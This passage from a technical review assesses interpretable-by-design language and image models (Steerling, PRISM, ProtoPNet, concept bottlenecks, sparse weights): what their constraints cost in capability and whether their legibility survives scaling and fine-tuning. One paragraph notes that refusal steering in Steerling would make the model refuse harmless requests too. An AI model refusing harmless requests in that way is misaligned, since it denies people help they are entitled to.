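The listed compute budgets also run only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about a 50-fold range, although Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The families with and without concepts shared only two budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹. Subtracting the best losses at those two budgets would measure the loss of capability more directly than comparing exponents does.

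Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study. The second formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, and it suggests that developers can use small concept models to plan large ones. It doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce capability, because that would require a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data.

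### Steerling against other models of its size

Madsen and colleagues report no such model. They compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, which were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column below is the average score on seven tests. The others separate the two mathematics tests from the other five, which cover general knowledge, science and common sense.

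| Model | All seven | Two mathematics tests | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 8.7 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 11.7 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 32.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 35.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 50.9 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 43.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling's overall average is 6.2 points below the average of the six other models. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive given how much less compute it used. But it averages higher than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its mathematics scores, and on the five other tests it has the lowest average in the table. During mid-training, when the developers added more mathematical text, its score on grade-school word problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Its lead over those two models is therefore probably due more to the choice of training data than to the architecture.

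Other differences may make the constraint seem to reduce capability more than it does. During the main run, the developers gradually masked more of the text, until the model had little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The excessive masking was a mistake unrelated to concepts, and mid-training with less masking raised the score again.

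Steerling fared worse against other models after instruction tuning (further training on examples of how to answer users' requests). It averaged 33.6 on six tests, ahead of LLaMA 2 at 27.9 but behind four other models, which scored between 37.4 and 55.4. Again, the models had different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. All of them also date from early 2025 or before, so matching them wouldn't make a model competitive in late 2026.

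The one properly matched comparison at 8 billion parameters tests only the training for steering. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling further on 10 billion tokens with and without the steering phases, and none of five capability scores changed by more than 1.6 points. Teaching a concept model to respond to steering therefore seems to cause little loss of capability. Both versions had the concept module, so the comparison can't show how the module itself affects capability.

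### Removing the residual path

The clearest evidence of how much the module reduces capability comes from a smaller experiment, in which Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter network. One kept the residual, as Steerling does. The other passed only the known and unknown concepts to the output layer, so nothing could bypass them.

Removing the residual raised the loss throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing among the test's four continuations gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues didn't know how this drop in performance would grow in a larger model, and they kept the residual.

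Even the stricter version could use its unknown concepts for whatever helped prediction, so a model restricted to the named concepts would probably have done worse still.

However, some of the loss may come from a memory-saving choice rather than from the concepts themselves. To make the module smaller, the developers built the vectors for all the unknown concepts from 256 underlying directions. Without the residual, the unknown concepts could therefore reach only 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions in this experiment, and the known concepts had to supply the rest. In another test, which kept the residual, storing the unknown vectors in full raised the concept module's share of the predictions from about 0.80 to 0.90. Repeating the no-residual test with full vectors would show how much of the loss came from the compression.

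### Why a loose constraint can look cheap

A constraint can't reduce capability much if the network can get around it. Steerling's output layer can use the residual for anything the concepts miss, so randomly switching off parts of the residual during training tightens the constraint. Steerling did this at a rate of 10% during the main run and 30% during mid-training. At 100%, the network would have to do without the residual, as in the stricter version above. Steerling's apparently small loss of capability therefore applies to a fairly loose constraint, and the one test at the strict end found a large loss.

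Other designs follow the same pattern. Softmax Linear Units hurt performance until an extra normalisation step let features spread across many neurons through again. On the object-shape images, a concept bottleneck kept its accuracy while its scores carried information beyond the listed concepts, but lost most of that accuracy when a penalty removed the extra information.

A constraint that barely reduces capability can still be useful. Ley and colleagues found that PRISM's prototypes changed the backbone's features even though a residual remained, and a developer may be satisfied with an explanation that covers most of a prediction. But anyone who claims that readability barely reduces capability should also measure how much of the computation became readable. Gao and colleagues do this by plotting loss against circuit size. Madsen and colleagues could do something similar by training models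 at several rates of residual dropout and plotting each model's loss against the share of its predictions that comes from named concepts alone.

The table lists the capability loss found for each constraint. Its tightness ratings are rough judgements based on how easily information can bypass the readable parts. The losses are measured in different units, so they don't give a precise ranking of the designs.

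| Constraint | Tightness | Largest size tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck for images, joint training | Loose, because scores can carry extra information | Image classifiers | 2.4 percentage points more errors on birds, none on knees |
| Prototype layer for images (ProtoPNet) | Loose, because patch vectors can carry anything useful | Image classifiers | From 3.5 points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate |
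| Softmax Linear Units with extra normalisation | Loose, because small values still reach the next layer | About 50 billion parameters | Close to none |
| Prototypes at the last step (PRISM) | Loose, because a residual remains | 1.6 billion parameters | Perplexity 5–15% higher at that size |
| Concept module with residual (Steerling) | Loose, because a residual and unnamed concepts remain | 8 billion parameters | Unknown at that size, for lack of a matched model |
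| Concept module without residual | Moderate, because most concepts are unnamed | 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the module | HellaSwag accuracy of about 31% instead of 36% |
| Parity bottleneck | Moderate, because attention is unrestricted | 1.3 billion parameters | An estimated 8 to 14 times the training cost for similar capability |
| Codebooks on attention, 8 codes active | Moderate, because feedforward layers are unrestricted | 410 million parameters | Accuracy of an ordinary model less than half the size |
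| Eight active neurons per feedforward layer | Tight within those layers, none on attention | Five layers, 8,192 neurons in each | Layers 8 times as wide for the same loss |
| Sparse weights | Tight, because nearly every connection is zero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for equal capability |

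## Whether models stay legible when scaled and fine-tuned

A legibility constraint is worth imposing only if the network stays legible. The legible parts could deteriorate when developers build a larger version of the model, train it for longer or fine-tune it for another purpose. Most of the evidence about language models comes from Steerling, because its developers measured its legibility at each of these steps.

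### Larger models

Madsen and colleagues measured Steerling's four legibility metrics on the concept models from their scaling study. They fitted each metric to the formula

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

where C is training compute and e is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute. The sign is plus for concept loss and independence loss, which should fall, and minus for concept contribution and concept alignment, which should rise.

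All four metrics improved with compute, in both next-token and diffusion models. Compute alone explained only about half to three-quarters of the variation between models (an R² of 0.49 to 0.75), because two models can use the same compute when one is larger and the other is trained on more text. Giving parameters and tokens separate terms raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. Larger networks mainly improved concept loss and independence loss, while more text mainly improved alignment. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger network has more room to keep concepts apart, and that more text clarifies what each one means. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best value of all four metrics at once.

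Madsen and colleagues then used both formulas to predict the metrics of Steerling itself.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling after the main run | Steerling after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
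| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The paper compares the predictions with the mid-trained model, and three of the four metrics come close. But mid-training included changes meant to improve some of these metrics, such as a wider independence penalty and more frequent removal of the residual, so the values after the main run are a fairer test. Against those values, the prediction from compute was too optimistic about concept contribution, and both predictions were too optimistic about alignment.

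Independence loss was the hardest metric to predict. Guide Labs describes Steerling's loss as better than predicted, which is true only for the formula that uses compute alone. The formula that uses parameters and tokens fitted the small diffusion models better, but the mid-trained model's loss was about 2.5 times what it predicted. The small models also give only a rough estimate of where the loss levels off. In the compute formula, the 90% interval for the loss with unlimited compute runs from 0 to about 3.7.

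### Better scores and human understanding

These trends don't show that people would find a larger model easier to understand. A model that ignored the text could achieve a concept loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs reports a loss of 0.0023 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, so there was little room to improve on this metric.

Independence loss has a different weakness because it depends on the size of the vectors. If the unknown part û is halved but otherwise unchanged, its covariances with the known part also halve. The loss squares those covariances, so it falls by 75%, even though û is just as predictable from the known concepts as before. Some of the improvement across model sizes could therefore come from changes in vector size. A measure based on correlation would avoid this problem.

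Concept alignment is closest to what a user cares about, but its scores come from a language model's ratings, and the Atlas study didn't compare models of different sizes. Debole and colleagues' results for image bottlenecks are another reason not to trust any single score.

None of the four metrics covers the layers below the concept module. Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share of the parameters to fall below 1% in frontier models. That would keep its overhead low but leave a growing part of the computation without named units.

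There is less evidence about how size affects other designs. In Ley and colleagues' prototype language models, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real token vector stayed between roughly 0.94 and 1.00 in scaling runs of up to 1.6 billion parameters. But training directly rewards this similarity, and a prototype can be close to real text even when people can't say what its neighbours have in common. Barez and colleagues report that models with sparse weights remain difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

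"Softmax Linear Units" had people judge how legible models of several sizes were. Its models' advantage over ordinary networks looked smaller at the largest size, but the sample was too small to show that the advantage had really shrunk.

### One long training run

Comparing finished models of different sizes can miss changes during a single run. Over Steerling's main run of 1.2 trillion tokens, only concept contribution clearly improved, from 0.62 to 0.85. Concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73, although more text should have improved it, judging by the small models. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run, rose to about 2.7 in the final third and ended at 1.91.

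Madsen and colleagues call this late rise entanglement, meaning that the known and unknown concepts came to carry overlapping information. They attribute it to two schedules that coincided in the final third of training: excessive masking, which also lowered the model's MMLU score, and less use of true concept labels, which made the output layer rely more on the model's own predictions.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is timing. Nobody repeated the full run, which took about 161,000 GPU-hours, with only one schedule changed. Mid-training is a partial check because it phased out the true labels completely, which should have made the overlap worse. But it also returned to lighter masking and began to penalise overlap between the known concepts and the residual. Independence loss fell by 19%, so relying on predicted concepts doesn't inevitably raise it.

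Earlier tests on models with about a billion parameters had not shown the effect. This may be because a short run trains on far fewer tokens under heavy masking, even on the same schedule. The team saw several warning signs during the main run but expected some of them to fade, so they continued to the planned end. The scaling formulas would not have helped, because a smooth curve fitted to finished models can't predict a sudden rise late in one run. A developer who wants to catch this kind of fault has to keep measuring legibility throughout the full-size run and be willing to stop the run.

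### After instruction tuning

Madsen and colleagues then turned Steerling into an assistant by training it on example conversations. They give the same metrics for all three stages:

| Metric | After the main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
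| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

They conclude that instruction tuning maintained the model's interpretability. Contribution and alignment did rise slightly. But independence loss rose by 85%, to a level above its peak in the main run. (Their text says that this loss decreased, evidently by mistake, because the same sentence describes more overlap.)

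Overlap matters for controlling the model because suppressing a known concept may leave the same information in the unknown ones. The higher concept contribution doesn't offset this problem, since it could rise even if unknown concepts had taken over some of the known concepts' functions.

The increase occurred even though training still penalised overlap. The developers labelled the conversations with the same annotator as the original training text and kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses, each with the same weight as the language modelling loss. These losses applied only to the last answer in each conversation. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in answers than in ordinary documents, where neighbouring passages tend to share a topic. If so, some of the increase may come from the kind of text rather than from damage to the model. Running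 all three versions of Steerling on the same documents would show how much.

### Fine-tuning without concept labels

During Steerling's instruction tuning, the developer labeled the new data and kept the legibility losses in the training objective. A company that adapts the model to its own documents may do neither, and the Steerling results don't cover that case.

The design suggests what could go wrong in fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues warn that once the model uses its own concept activations, the language modelling loss can make them carry extra information. Ordinary fine-tuning would have no concept loss to pull the activations back towards their labels. If the company also stopped switching off parts of the residual, the language modelling loss wouldn't depend on the concept activations. The layers below would keep changing, but nothing would adjust the known head to match.

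This kind of mismatch can happen in ordinary networks. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tracks features from sparse autoencoders while a network learns one task after another. It distinguishes concepts that the network keeps, those that only seem to disappear, and those that are lost. Some concepts became harder for a linear classifier to detect over time. Steerling's known head is also a linear detector, so an old head could miss a concept that the network still represents.

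*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning disrupted some individual features even though hidden activations before and after still pointed in very similar directions. Checking that hidden states have barely moved therefore wouldn't show that a model's features are intact. A developer could test Steerling by fine-tuning two copies on the same text, one with the concept labels and losses and one without. Comparing how well each copy detects concepts, and how each responds when someone removes them, would isolate the effect of the labels and losses.

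Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes replacing some fine-tuning with steering, which changes a model's concept activations directly. In its Steerling model, Guide Labs suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, or replaced a prompt's concept activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Together, these methods reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA, so the difference between models may explain some of the result. Copying a refusal's activations would make Steerling refuse harmless requests too, so a developer still needs a way to decide which prompts to use it on. Steering also doesn't help a company that wants to teach the model something new.

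Steerling's training stopped before reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to test that stage separately. It proves that imitating examples can shift the language of a model's written reasoning only by a limited amount, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has no such limit. In its experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift when the task was new to the model, and models trained from different random seeds became less legible to one another. These results concern written reasoning and may not carry over to concept vectors, but they suggest that a model can pass a legibility test after instruction tuning and fail it later.

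### Prototypes after the backbone changes

The most direct test of fine-tuning comes from image classifiers. Each prototype in a ProtoPNet is the vector that the backbone computed for one patch of a training image. Further training of the backbone changes the vector it computes for that patch, so the prototype may now match something else, even though the explanation can still show the original patch.

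In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) trained a ProtoPNet on the 200 bird species in four successive groups, without keeping any images from earlier groups. To see whether old prototypes still matched the same parts of a photograph, they measured the overlap between the similarity maps from before and after later training, on a scale from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (identical regions).

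They compared their own method, ICICLE, with several others. Before the network learns a new group, ICICLE stores a copy of it. For each new image, it finds the position that best matches an old prototype and penalises any change in similarity there:

penalty = Σ |old similarity − new similarity| × S

The mask S is 1 at the best-matching position and 0 at the other 48, so the network can still change how it represents the rest of the image. ICICLE also starts new prototypes close to old ones, because a new species' wing often resembles one the network has already learned.

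In the table, accuracy is for a network that knows which group each test image belongs to.

| Training on new species | Overlap of similarity maps | Accuracy on the first group | Accuracy on the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | Prototypes preserved | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 0.334 | 24.4% | 60.2% |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 52.3% | 72.3% |

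Plain fine-tuning destroyed most of the old matches. It also destroyed the network's ability to recognise the first group, so this row isn't evidence that explanations become wrong while answers stay right. ICICLE kept much more of both but still forgot a lot. A network with a frozen backbone preserved the prototypes but learned new species poorly.

The overlap shows only where a prototype matches. A prototype could keep matching the head of a bird while the feature it responds to changes from the shape of the beak to a compression artefact. ICICLE was also less accurate than two methods for ordinary networks, averaging 65.4% over the four groups compared with their 75.0% and 77.5%. Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that some practitioners who need a system to keep learning may choose an ordinary network and explain it afterwards.

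### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar images

Even without further training, a model's inputs can also differ from its training data. An X-ray might be noisier than the training images but still clear enough for a radiologist to correct the model's concept predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested whether such corrections still help in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). On the bird task, they kept only a quarter of the concepts and added black and white specks to the test images.

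Concept embeddings were much more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck on clean images (74.4% compared with 56.5%). But even with every concept corrected, they were much less accurate on speckled images than on clean ones, while the ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both. Correcting a concept in the ordinary bottleneck replaces its whole score with a fixed value, so once every concept is corrected, the image no longer affects the answer. A corrected embedding still depends on the image, so the specks still affect the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

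Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept's vector from a part g that is the same for every image and a part r(x) that depends on the image:

vector = g + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p that the concept is present. At 99% confidence the network keeps about 92% of r(x), and at 60% it keeps about 3%. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so r(x), the image-dependent part, shrinks when it is least reliable. Training also drops r(x) at random so that the network learns to work without it.

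MixCEM matched the accuracy of embeddings on clean images of birds and gained much more from corrections on noisy ones. Without corrections, however, it wasn't robust to noise. With specks on 5% of the pixels, it identified only 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for embeddings. It also can't help when an image is so distorted that the expert no longer recognises the concepts. These tests change the images but not the network, so they don't show whether its concepts would survive fine-tuning on new data.

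### Sparse models and their zeros

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model with sparse weights and then checked its circuits. A developer could do it in three ways:

- Keep every zero fixed and adjust only the nonzero weights. The network would have the same connections as before, but possibly less ability to learn a new task.
- Keep the original rule, which zeroes all but the largest weights after each step. The number of connections would stay the same, though training could move them.
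- Adjust every weight freely. The zeros would soon disappear, and so would the short list of connections that makes the network traceable.

Keeping the zero weights at zero during fine-tuning wouldn't keep a unit's meaning the same. In the string-closing circuit found by Gao and colleagues, one channel is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on a language with a third kind of quotation mark. The strengths of the same few connections could change so that the channel separates the new mark from the two old ones. The channel's old label would then be wrong, even though a diagram of the connections would look the same.

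Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights would make a convenient test, because researchers could run the old Python functions on the fine-tuned model and count how many still pass. They would have to use both the original kind of text and the new kind to separate changes in the model from changes in the data.

### What the architecture guarantees

Properties that the architecture enforces can't deteriorate, but others have to be checked after training. Korznikov and colleagues draw this distinction for their own language model. Its design ensures that at most eight neurons per layer fire for each token, but they had to check whether those neurons meant anything to people. In addition to running an automated test, they inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a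 story. They would need to repeat the check after a new training run or further training of this model.

| Design | What the architecture guarantees | Whether the guarantee survives further training | What people still have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | A connection with a weight of zero carries nothing | Only if the developer keeps enforcing the zeros | What each remaining weight does |
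| Eight active neurons per layer | The layer's output is the sum of at most eight known vectors | Yes | What makes each neuron fire |
| Steerling and PRISM | The parts of each token's score add up exactly | Yes | Whether each vector fits its name or its examples |
| Concept bottleneck without a side channel | The answer depends only on the concept scores | Yes | Whether a score carries more than its concept |
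| ProtoPNet | The answer is a weighted sum of similarity scores | Yes, but the pictures go out of date when the backbone changes | What makes two patches similar |

A guarantee about a model's structure is useful even if the meanings of its parts change. The exact sum in Steerling lets a developer find which vectors raised a token's score, and corrections in an ordinary bottleneck still work on noisy images because its values are fixed.

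But the same guarantee can make drift harder to notice. Suppose fine-tuning changes Steerling's vector for "medical advice" until it mostly raises the scores of advertising language. The contributions to each token's score would still add up exactly, and the interface would still display the old name. Only a new test of the concept on human-labelled text would reveal the change.
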